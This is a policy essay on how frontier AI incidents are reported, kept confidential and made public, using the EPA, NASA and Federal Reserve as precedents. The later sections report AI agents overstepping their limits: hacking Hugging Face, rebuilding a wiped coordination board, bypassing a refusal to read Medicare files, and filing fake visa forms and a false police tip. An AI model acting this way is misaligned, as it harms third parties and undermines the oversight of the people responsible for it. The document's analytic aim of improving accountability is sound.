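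That company knows that its pumps stopped, and perhaps that the attacker used Halden's model. It doesn't know that Halden had already found the fault, or that an institute had warned a rival about the same weakness. It could easily prove the damage, as Papadopoulos would expect of an affected party, but it couldn't prove that somebody could have prevented it.

Researchers can test released models and read published safety documents, but they have no right to see the internal information behind them. The EU gives approved researchers access to data from the largest social media platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to society, but the AI Act has no equivalent for frontier models. Journalists depend heavily on leaks, and SB 53 gives their sources limited help. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the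 Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to the press.

People in countries with no part in the exchange are worst off. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act guarantees that their governments will hear about an incident. A poor country may also have a market too small for a threat of exclusion to worry a developer. Its citizens didn't elect any of the officials who receive the warnings, so their only claim to an account is that the technology affects them. Black's observation about which claimants regulators ignore suggests that regulators will give this claim little weight.

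### The case for keeping secrets

Defenders of confidentiality also have good reasons. Halden's report explains how to make a model write working attacks on water plants, and publishing it before the repair would help attackers more than anyone else. The California Legislature justified its exemptions on similar grounds, saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

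Protecting trade secrets is a weaker but still valid reason for confidentiality. A developer that has spent heavily on a training method could lose its lead if rivals read about the method in a safety report. Companies may also write more frankly for one trusted official than for the public, although how much more is an empirical question.

Accountability can do harm. Papadopoulos warns that people who feel overexposed may follow procedures mechanically or avoid any decision that might attract blame, and that negotiators sometimes need privacy to reach a compromise. In *Calling Regulators to Account*, Black mentions a minority of scholars who think that demands for accountability can stop a regulator from doing its job properly.

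Some evidence also supports the defence. In *New Modes of Governance and Democratic Accountability*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2011) drew on research into EU policy-making outside the legislature, including arrangements with private companies, in areas such as energy, securities markets, competition policy and industrial self-regulation. They looked at democratic control through parliaments, the involvement of many interested groups, and the public sphere. They found that, "in our cases at least", these ways of making policy did not harm existing patterns of democratic accountability.

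This usefully corrects the theory but supports only a modest conclusion. The researchers called their evidence illustrative, and an arrangement can leave accountability unharmed when there was little of it to begin with. They also found that including interested groups and civil society didn't guarantee democratic accountability in the strict sense. Harm to people outside a policy area was more likely to get systematic attention if the arrangement had an institutional link to the European Parliament. This finding fits Papadopoulos's complaint about networks cut off from elected bodies, and it gives AI regulators a reason to build institutional links to those bodies.

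The reasons for secrecy also don't justify everything that regulators now keep secret. The attack method is dangerous until developers repair their models, and perhaps for longer. Halden's training method may deserve protection for years. But neither is a reason to keep the public from eventually learning that Halden filed a report in February, or that the regulator took six weeks to open it. Only the argument about candour is broad enough to justify hiding those facts, and officials have an obvious interest in making it.

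### Partial remedies

Closed briefings for legislators would keep technical details from attackers while letting elected politicians ask questions. Papadopoulos describes a problem with this, drawing on political scientist Katrin Auel's research into how national parliaments supervise their governments in EU affairs. Parliaments were better informed when they joined informal negotiations with the government, but this meant adopting opaque practices themselves. This made governments more accountable to parliament but made its members less accountable to voters.

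Legislators may be unable to evaluate what they learn in a confidential briefing. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, attended a secret briefing on the government's warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he couldn't properly evaluate the programme because he wasn't free to consult his staff. The public first read about the programme in December 2005. A committee on AI incidents would need its own engineers with security clearances and the right to say publicly that it was dissatisfied, even if it couldn't say why.

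**Delayed publication** makes sense because many secrets become less dangerous with time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, generally gives the supplier 90 days to fix a flaw. If the supplier fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. The deadline protects users and puts pressure on slow suppliers. AI faults are harder to handle this way because a developer may block one version of a jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it. A regulator could allow extensions, provided it announced each one.

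Whoever controls the delay before publication can abuse it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may read secret material, completed a report on Russian activity in Britain in 2019. The prime minister cleared it for publication only after that December's general election, and it came out in July 2020, too late for voters to use in that election. A publication date fixed in law, with an independent judge deciding on exceptions, would be safer than a minister's judgement.

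A public register would show that a report exists without revealing its contents. Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025. About a week after it tells a supplier about a flaw, it publishes the supplier's name, the product and the deadline. For frontier AI, an entry might give the developer, the general type of incident, the dates of the report and the regulator's first response, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The regulator could hold back an entry for a few weeks if revealing that the report exists would help an attacker.

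The dates would let outsiders scrutinise the regulator as well as the developer. A legislator who noticed six weeks without a response could ask for an explanation without knowing how the attack worked. American nuclear power, the industry people most often cite in favour of confidential exchange, already has a similar arrangement. INPO's peer reviews are confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts most plants' event notices on its website, usually within days, and publishes most of its inspection reports.

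A register would embarrass honest developers if readers assumed that the company with the most entries was the most dangerous. It would also miss anything developers never reported. It could still show whether officials act on the reports they receive.

**Notice to victims** would help the people with the most direct claim to an explanation. One model is European data protection law, which generally requires the organisation responsible for personal data to tell people without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. SB 53 contains no general duty to tell victims about an AI incident, and the federal practices that recommend telling them are voluntary.

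The water plant's owner already knows about the attack and needs the notice to say when Halden discovered the fault, whom it told and what they did. That information could help show whether Halden was reckless, so Halden's lawyers would probably advise it to write as little as possible unless the law specified the contents. A developer also can't notify people it can't identify, and an attacker who misuses a model may leave the developer with no record of the target.

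Where the developer does know the target, it can send a warning across a border more easily than a regulator can share a confidential file. Halden could warn a water company in a country with no testing institute on the same day as one in California, and that company could tell its own government. Halden generally has no legal duty to give such warnings unless the incident involves personal data.

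## Do penalties and publicity reduce what firms disclose?

Halden's lawyers would advise a vague notice because a candid one could help somebody sue. Supporters of secrecy have a similar worry, that companies will tell officials less if what they say can lead to fines or publicity. Researchers have tested this on polluters, pilots and central bankers, but hardly at all on AI developers. Most of their evidence suggests that penalties can increase disclosure if they are much harsher for companies that hide information than for those that report it. The evidence on publicity is more mixed.

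### The arithmetic of owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it pays to report your own offence. In their simplest model, a regulator catches a silent offender with probability p and imposes a penalty s. An offender who confesses pays r instead. If offenders care only about the average cost, they confess when

r ≤ p × s

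Suppose the regulator catches one in five offenders who stay silent and fines each one it catches $100,000. Silence then costs an offender $20,000 on average, so an offender will confess if the penalty for confessing is $20,000 or less. If that penalty is exactly $20,000, the rule deters as many people as before, because breaking it costs the same on average whether or not the offender confesses. Officials no longer have to look for the people who confess, so they can concentrate on those who say they did nothing. They still have to investigate, because otherwise nobody who stayed silent would be caught and nobody would pay to confess.

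Kaplow and Shavell thought governments often reduced penalties too little for offenders who confessed, even where those who stayed silent had a good chance of escaping. In their model, the reduction should grow as the chance of catching the offender shrinks, so someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a larger reduction than someone who confesses when the police are close to catching them.

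The model has no term for publicity, but it is easy to add one. Let m be what a company loses when its own report becomes public, for example through cancelled orders. Let n be what it loses when the public learns that it hid something. The company now reports if

r + m ≤ p × (s + n)

Suppose that reporting its fault would bring Halden, the fictional developer, a $4 million fine and cost it $6 million in lost sales. If Halden hides the fault, the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Halden would then be fined $50 million and lose another $20 million from the scandal. The table shows three changes, each of which would be enough on its own to make reporting the cheaper choice, with costs in millions of dollars.

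| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Halden's choice | Who learns of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% × 70 = 7 | Hide | Regulator and public, one time in ten |
| Safe harbour: no fine for reporting | 0 + 6 = 6 | 7 | Report | Regulator and public |
| More inspection: detection rises to 15% | 10 | 15% × 70 = 10.5 | Report | Regulator and public |
| Confidential reports | 4 + 0 = 4 | 7 | Report | Regulator only |

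All three changes work, but only confidentiality reduces what the public learns. Under confidentiality, the regulator learns of every fault, but the public learns of none, when it would previously have learned of one in ten.

The changes also affect how hard Halden tries to avoid faults. Since it picks the cheaper option, a fault costs it $7 million without any of these changes, $6 million with a safe harbour and $4 million with confidential reports. More inspection raises the cost to $10 million, so it is the only change that gives Halden a stronger reason to be careful. The extra inspection also costs the government money and requires inspectors who can recognise a fault in a model.

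The result depends on the figures. If the regulator discovered only one hidden fault in 20, hiding would cost $3.5 million on average, and Halden would report only if it got both a safe harbour and confidentiality. Delayed publication might be a compromise. If a two-year delay reduced the lost sales from $6 million to $2 million, reporting would cost $6 million. That is less than hiding would cost at the original rate of detection, so Halden would report, and the public would learn of the fault two years late.

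Halden also has to know about the fault before it can report it. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances. Some firms may prefer not to know about their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that a company has to search systematically to find many of its violations, but the search may make a regulator more likely to discover them, perhaps because a disgruntled employee talks. Suppose a thorough test raises Halden's chance of detection from 5 to 10 per cent because it leaves transcripts behind. A developer that expects to find a fault and hide it would double its expected cost by testing. A heavy penalty for concealment could therefore persuade it to test less, unless the law also requires the tests.

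### Polluters and the Environmental Protection Agency

The most useful evidence about companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy, in force since 1995, reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds a violation, promptly tells the EPA, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The reduction applies to the punitive part of the fine, and the EPA keeps the right to recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, the revised policy requires the company to report within 21 days of discovery and to have found the problem independently, not because an inspector was about to find it.

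Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, list two exclusions that matter for AI. The policy doesn't cover violations similar to one the facility had in the past several years, or violations that caused serious actual harm. Even so, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under it between 1997 and 2003, and a later count in the National Law Review put the total since 1995 at nearly 28,000 facilities.

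Companies are likeliest to disclose their own violations "when they fear they will get caught", according to Toffel and Short's summary of this line of research. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined the EPA's records of disclosures with data on its enforcement. An early version of the research, *Turning Themselves In*, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or singled them out in a campaign aimed at their type of business. In one such campaign, the EPA wrote to small steel mills and encouraged them to disclose violations before it and the states stepped up their inspections.

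The model predicts this, since a recent inspection makes the next one easier to imagine and raises the company's estimate of p. But the EPA tends to inspect facilities with bad records, which may disclose more because they have more violations to report. Other research on the same policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions led more companies to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

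A bigger weakness of the Audit Policy is that companies mostly disclosed minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that these were often failures to file paperwork, such as a report on chemicals. The National Law Review similarly reported that about 55 per cent of the violations were under a law that mainly requires companies to tell officials and neighbours which hazardous chemicals they hold or release, and only 17 per cent were under the Clean Air Act. A regulator that only counted disclosures would not have seen that most were minor. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, which explains part of this pattern. Companies may also have disclosed small violations to seem cooperative.

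The EPA could still learn something from the disclosures. Toffel and Short thought admitting a violation could be what economists call a costly signal, one that bad companies find too expensive to fake. Joining a voluntary programme with a logo costs almost nothing, so it is a poor signal. In a 2008 version of their study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they looked at facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that, on average, those that disclosed violations afterwards had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records.

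The version published in 2011 concluded that regulators used disclosure as a quick way to identify companies that policed themselves, and that these companies deserved the relief. *Should you turn yourself in?*, a study of hazardous waste, also finds that inspectors visited disclosers less often, but that facilities with poor records got the larger reduction. If that is right, a company could disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away from a serious one. Among 178 chemical facilities, those that used the policy had much the same emissions trends afterwards as those that didn't, and formal enforcement best predicted a fall in emissions.

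An AI regulator that received a frank report from Halden would therefore be unwise to inspect the firm less, at least until it had checked that the rest of Halden's record was as good as the report suggested. The kind of pressure may also matter. In a 2010 study, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's view that activists can help by watching companies too.

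Evidence from accounting suggests that more punishment doesn't always bring more confessions. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected misreported earnings. Companies were more likely to do this when others in their industry had put informal pressure on them, and less likely in response to formal sanctions by regulators. One possible reason is that correcting published earnings immediately draws investors' attention, and perhaps a regulator's. If managers see others punished and conclude that confession also leads to punishment, sanctions raise r along with s.

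### Pilots and NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but aviation had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the US space agency, to collect the reports. NASA has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, and it has collected the reports since 1976.

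A pilot who climbs through the wrong altitude can send NASA an account of what happened. The FAA may not use that account against the pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent, not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
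- the FAA hasn't found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

To provide that proof, NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and sends it back. It removes names and other identifying details from the report before releasing it. But it leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it passes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it passes to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

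The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots but also from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It has received more than two million since it began. NASA puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. A journalist can read how a tired crew nearly landed on a taxiway but can't find out who they were. In the model, removing names reduces m to almost nothing without hiding the event.

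Reporting is voluntary, so NASA warns users that even a database this large can't show how often something happens. If one airport has 200 reports of near-collisions and another has 100, the first may be more dangerous or busier, or its pilots may be more willing to report. Pilots also gain most from reporting mistakes they think the FAA has already seen, since immunity does little for them if nobody noticed. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report to clarify details, but they don't generally investigate whether the account is true.

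Nobody can say how many reports the immunity produced, because the programme introduced immunity, anonymity and an independent recipient at nearly the same time. Almost three decades later, as Toffel and Short note, the US General Accounting Office found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating how well the reporting programme worked. Pilots' continued reporting is good evidence that they trust the programme, but much weaker evidence that fewer of them would report if the immunity were narrower.

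### How generous should a safe harbour be?

Some American states gave companies limited or sweeping immunity from penalties for environmental violations they reported themselves. Some gave them "privilege", which keeps a company's own audit documents out of court. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across the states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and the number of government inspections. Sweeping immunity tended to increase both, which the researchers attribute to companies having less reason to prevent pollution. In the Halden example too, a company that faces milder consequences for a fault it confesses has less reason to avoid the fault.

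*Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure to the EPA but none that privilege did. These results are compatible, because a company whose audit documents are shielded from opposing lawyers may look harder for problems and quietly fix them without reporting any more than before. That would reduce pollution, but a neighbour who fell ill would have a weaker case in court. For AI, privilege over safety tests would be a serious concession, because harmed third parties already have so few other ways to learn what a developer knew.

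A safe harbour also has to be predictable. From 1978 the US Justice Department offered leniency, at prosecutors' discretion, to companies that confessed to price-fixing, and about one company a year applied. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and possible even afterwards. Applications soon rose to about one a month. Price-fixing companies have a special reason to hurry, because a partner may confess first and take the only full pardon. A developer that hides a fault alone doesn't face that pressure, but California's whistleblower protections give it some reason to report before an employee does.

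Someone also has to check that the company did what it promised. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a separate disclosure programme for airlines, that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. An airline that reports a problem first and fixes it can usually expect a letter instead of a fine. Southwest kept flying many of the planes for another week, on more than 1,400 flights, and an FAA supervisor who knew about the missed inspections allowed this. Several of the planes turned out to have cracks. Two of the supervisor's inspectors told Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. The programme had produced an honest report, but the officials who received it did not make sure the planes were inspected before they flew again.

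Kara's brief for GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, and these cases suggest a fairly narrow design. If Halden reported a fault within a few days of discovering it, the regulator would waive its own fine. The waiver would lapse if Halden left out a test result, missed the repair deadline, or had the same fault again. The regulator could still suspend the model, and victims could still sue.

It would make sense to exclude serious harm from the waiver, as the EPA and the FAA do. Officials usually hear about a death or a shut-down water plant anyway, so they have little need to offer a waiver to learn of it. The chance that they discover a near miss inside a company may be close to zero, and by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning the penalty reduction should be largest in such cases. This would mean forgoing nearly all penalties for near misses that the developer reported on time.

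How much a waiver would change depends on the law it modifies. California's SB 53 doesn't fine a developer for having an incident, and it keeps the report secret, so a developer already risks little by reporting. It also risks little by staying silent, because with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the maximum $1 million fine for a violation costs $100,000 on average, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every two hours. A higher penalty for concealment, or a better chance of discovering it, would probably achieve more in California than a safe harbour. In the EU, fines are far larger, so a waiver would remove a real reason to keep quiet.

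### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

A natural experiment at the US Federal Reserve shows more clearly than any of these programmes what happens when people who have spoken in private learn that the public will read what they say. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee meets about eight times a year to set interest rates, and staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members thought the recordings didn't survive. In October 1993, under pressure from Henry González, who chaired the House banking committee, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts existed going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that transcripts would be published.

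For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Formal votes would have missed much of the disagreement, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. In earlier work on the same years, Meade had found that members disagreed in roughly 30 per cent of cases in the discussion but dissented in about 8 per cent of votes. After 1993, members became less likely to voice any disagreement with Greenspan.

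Defenders of confidentiality predict this loss. But other things also changed during the 1990s, and a single committee has no obvious comparison group. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat partly addressed this problem by comparing newer members with long-serving ones. They reasoned that publicity would matter more to newer members, who still had reputations to make, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 1993. They used software that sorts words into topics to analyse every meeting under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006.

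Discussions became more scripted after the change, with fewer interruptions and questions. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to experienced members, apparently because they had prepared more. When the committee then turned to choosing a policy, the newer members took less part in the debate and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. Hansen and colleagues call the change in the economic review "discipline" and the change in the policy debate "conformity".

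To weigh the gain in discipline against the loss of dissent, the researchers measured whose topics other members later took up. The newer members became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the gain probably outweighed the loss. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the study didn't test whether the Fed's decisions improved. A well-prepared speech may get more attention without leading to a better interest rate.

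Both papers imply that publicity can do harm even when it is delayed. Members changed how they spoke although the transcripts would not be released for five years, by which time many of them would have left. A developer's engineers might become similarly guarded in a meeting with a regulator if they expected a transcript to be published years later, but they might also bring better data. The two halves of the Fed's meetings suggest that a regulator could publish the facts a company presents, since an audience encourages preparation, and give more protection to the discussion of what to do, since an audience discourages dissent there. The regulator could still publish its eventual decision and the reasons for it.

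The committee's members had to attend and speak, but a developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and the Fed's experience can't show how many would. Publicity about companies can also have the opposite effect. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency began issuing more press releases about serious violations found by its inspectors, and other workplaces nearby improved their compliance. In the model, publicising what inspectors find, rather than what companies volunteer, raises n, the cost of being exposed, and leaves m unchanged. An AI regulator could similarly name developers that concealed a fault and temporarily withhold the names of those that reported one.

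### A handful of AI developers

The evidence from pilots is about individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake protects their licence, and the airline's sales hardly suffer. At a frontier developer, the engineer who finds a fault, the lawyer who reads the draft report and the chief executive who approves it have different things to lose. Immunity from a fine doesn't help an engineer who expects to lose a promotion for reporting, and it may matter little to a chief executive with a launch in ten days. If the regulator delays the launch, the delay could cost far more than any fine, and no safe harbour can sensibly promise to let a developer launch a dangerous model.

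One answer would be to let engineers report on their own behalf to an outside body modelled on NASA's programme, and to protect them from penalties for honest mistakes. SB 53's whistleblower rules come closest to this, but they protect people who think something is seriously wrong, whereas NASA's reporters mostly describe ordinary errors. An engineer who accidentally left an agent's network access open would be more like NASA's reporters. Unless the law prevented it, the company could still sue or dismiss the engineer for revealing secrets, a risk most pilots don't face.

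American airspace has tens of thousands of flights a day, so an anonymous account of a missed altitude could describe any of them, but readers can often guess which frontier developer a report is about. Small control failures might be common enough to report anonymously. If five developers each recorded 200 a year, a body could publish all 1,000 without names, and readers couldn't tell which developer was behind each one. Leaving out the name wouldn't hide the developer if a single agent broke into a government department.

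Rare events also make it harder to learn whether a policy works. Short and Toffel had thousands of disclosures to analyse, while an AI regulator may get a dozen serious reports a year. If that number doubles after the regulator introduces a safe harbour, companies may have become more honest or their models more dangerous. The regulator could distinguish between these explanations by having inspectors read a random sample of a developer's agent logs and check what share of the reportable events the company had reported. If the company reported 20 of 40 such events one year and three-quarters of them the next, it has become more candid, even if the total number of reports has changed. Aviation's voluntary reporting has no comparable count of all reportable events, but AI regulators could estimate one from agent logs, as long as the logs are tamper-resistant.

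The effects of inspection seem to carry over best, because they don't depend on anonymity or large numbers. An evaluator working inside the company would raise p for faults that no outsider could see. Inspection isn't needed for every incident. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may publish first, so the developer gains little by waiting. But a near miss in a developer's own test environment has no outside victim who could report it.

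Polluters and pilots also generally know what counts as a violation, because a permit gives a limit in tonnes and an air traffic controller assigns an altitude in feet. Officials are still defining the categories that apply to frontier developers. If an event isn't reportable, as California decided about the Hugging Face attack, a company faces no penalty for not disclosing it, and raising the fine from $1 million to $100 million would make no difference. OpenAI notified the EU about the attack anyway, so legal penalties can't be the only motive for disclosure. But a regulator that wants to hear about unfamiliar failures will have to define reportable events broadly in advance, and then forgive companies that misjudge whether an event qualifies.

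## Does shared information reach someone who acts on it?

Even if a developer reports everything, someone must still read the report, understand it and act on it. Three cases from 2026 have enough recorded dates to trace a warning from one person to the next. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines read non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Between May and August, Anthropic's test models sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department and a made-up murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

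### Who knew what, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Developer recognises it | 20 July | By 12 August | Late September | 28 September |
| Notice to victim | Hugging Face had found the breach itself by 16 July | 10 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Notice to government | EU AI Office, date unclear | 10 September | 8 October (State Department), 9 October (Super Intelligence Force) | 7 October (police), 9 October (Super Intelligence Force) |
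| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, the following week by OpenAI | 24 September | 9 October | 9 October |
| From event to recognition | 7 days | Up to 54 days | About 3 to 9 weeks for the August forms, 4 to 5 months for the May one | 72 days |
| From recognition to notice | Unclear | At least 29 days | About 1 to 2½ weeks | 9 days |
| From event to public disclosure | 3 days | 97 days | 39 to 69 days for the August forms, over 4 months for the May one | 83 days |

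The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage of it. The delays are counted from the last day of the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions a longer, five-day period, during which the agents also broke into other outside computers.

Most of the Medicare dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one day more than the 83 between the Australian dates because it was still 18 June in San Francisco when the agent got in.

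*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) gives the police dates. The visa dates are less exact. *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* (NDTV Profit) quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) reports when the company contacted the State Department. PJ Media, a partisan site, dates 19 of the forms to August 2025, but MeriTalk, following the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026.

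### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own agents. OpenAI had missed an earlier chance in May, when its engineers misread some of the agents' traffic.

GovAI notes that the breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so the state's Office of Emergency Services had no mandatory report to act on. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, whether or not it had to. Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, write that the AI Office judged this disclosure insufficient. The AI Office sent further questions on 6 November, three and a half months after OpenAI identified its agents, and appears to have announced no finding since.

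Outsiders learned more from voluntary investigations. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day METR, which had examined the incident with OpenAI's agreement, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Other developers therefore had a detailed account within six weeks of OpenAI's discovery. But an investigator who needs the company's permission can't demand information it leaves out. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the breach, and if the case goes far enough, a judge could order the company to produce records. OpenAI told ABC News that the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

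On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, gave countries outside these arrangements an account of the incident in its first thematic brief. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, no human had directed the agents' individual steps. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The brief can inform any government that reads it, but the panel can't compel developers or regulators to act.

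Information passed fastest from OpenAI to Anthropic. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found three incidents. Anthropic published them on 30 July, within about ten days of OpenAI's discovery, and later found a fourth. OpenAI also searched its own records and found the Medicare breach that way, a spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

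### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, early in September, but the company did not formally notify the government until about a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The notice arrived by email at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived and began validating it after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as "low".

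The news then took four more days to reach the top of government. On 19 September, a representative of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked whether anyone had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. Nobody had, because the agency had been focused on repairs. The representative suggested getting the institute's advice on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". In the end, the institute, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the prime minister's office all heard that day.

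Even then, officials were not sure what the agent had done. Gallagher said they became confident only after a technical briefing from OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later.

No law required OpenAI to send the email. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

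The government did respond in other ways. It moved the portal's data to a more secure system, ordered a rapid review, and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese promised a regulator, significant penalties and mandatory reporting in a bill planned for 2027. The recommendation on reporting was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics adds that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, a form of safe harbour.

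Other governments may learn less than they could from the case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the government's announcement, but the government withheld the review's findings, so a minister in Wellington or Ottawa can copy the recommendations but cannot check the findings behind them. OpenAI has at least said publicly what it would change. Fischer and Presta report that it apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

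The harm was small. Marles said the files were "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, so the officials who rated the impact as low weren't careless. But the rating covered only the damage to one portal. It had no category for an agent that had bypassed a refusal, which was what alarmed ministers.

### The visa forms and the murder tip

Neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police realised that they had heard from a machine. The visa forms were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached a detective. Anthropic found both cases through a search of its transcripts that began in July. PJ Media quotes the company as saying it looked for serious cybersecurity incidents first and then broadened the search to milder cases, which may be why it didn't find these two until late September.

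Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police made the episode public on 9 October and called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. Hoefer points out that an episode like this involves at least three separate time periods. The police complaint combined two of them, the time to detect the tip and the time to report it. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of the 81 days before it told the police.

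Anthropic had no clear legal duty to tell anyone, but on 9 October it also told the White House's Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk quotes the Force's head, Jay Clayton, as saying that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic said it had restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

Other developers could learn from the report that Anthropic published that day, which sorted the incidents into four types of behaviour. According to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, the report left out the agencies' names, at the request of some of them, and did not give the number of incidents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, thought the disclosures insufficient and wanted Anthropic to investigate the causes further. There is no sign that any authority has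 made it do so.

### Not noticing

A warning can fail because nobody notices the event, because the developer doesn't report it, because the recipient doesn't pass it on, or because whoever ends up with it doesn't act. Two of the incidents have exact enough dates to show where the time went before the public heard:

| | Developer unaware | Developer aware, authority not told | Authority told, public not |
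|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (97 days) | 54 days, 56% | 29 days, 30% | 14 days, 14% |
| Police tip (83 days) | 72 days, 87% | 9 days, 11% | 2 days, 2% |

OpenAI may have known about the Medicare breach a few days before 12 August, which would move those days from the first column to the second. Even so, most of the delay probably came before there was anything to report.

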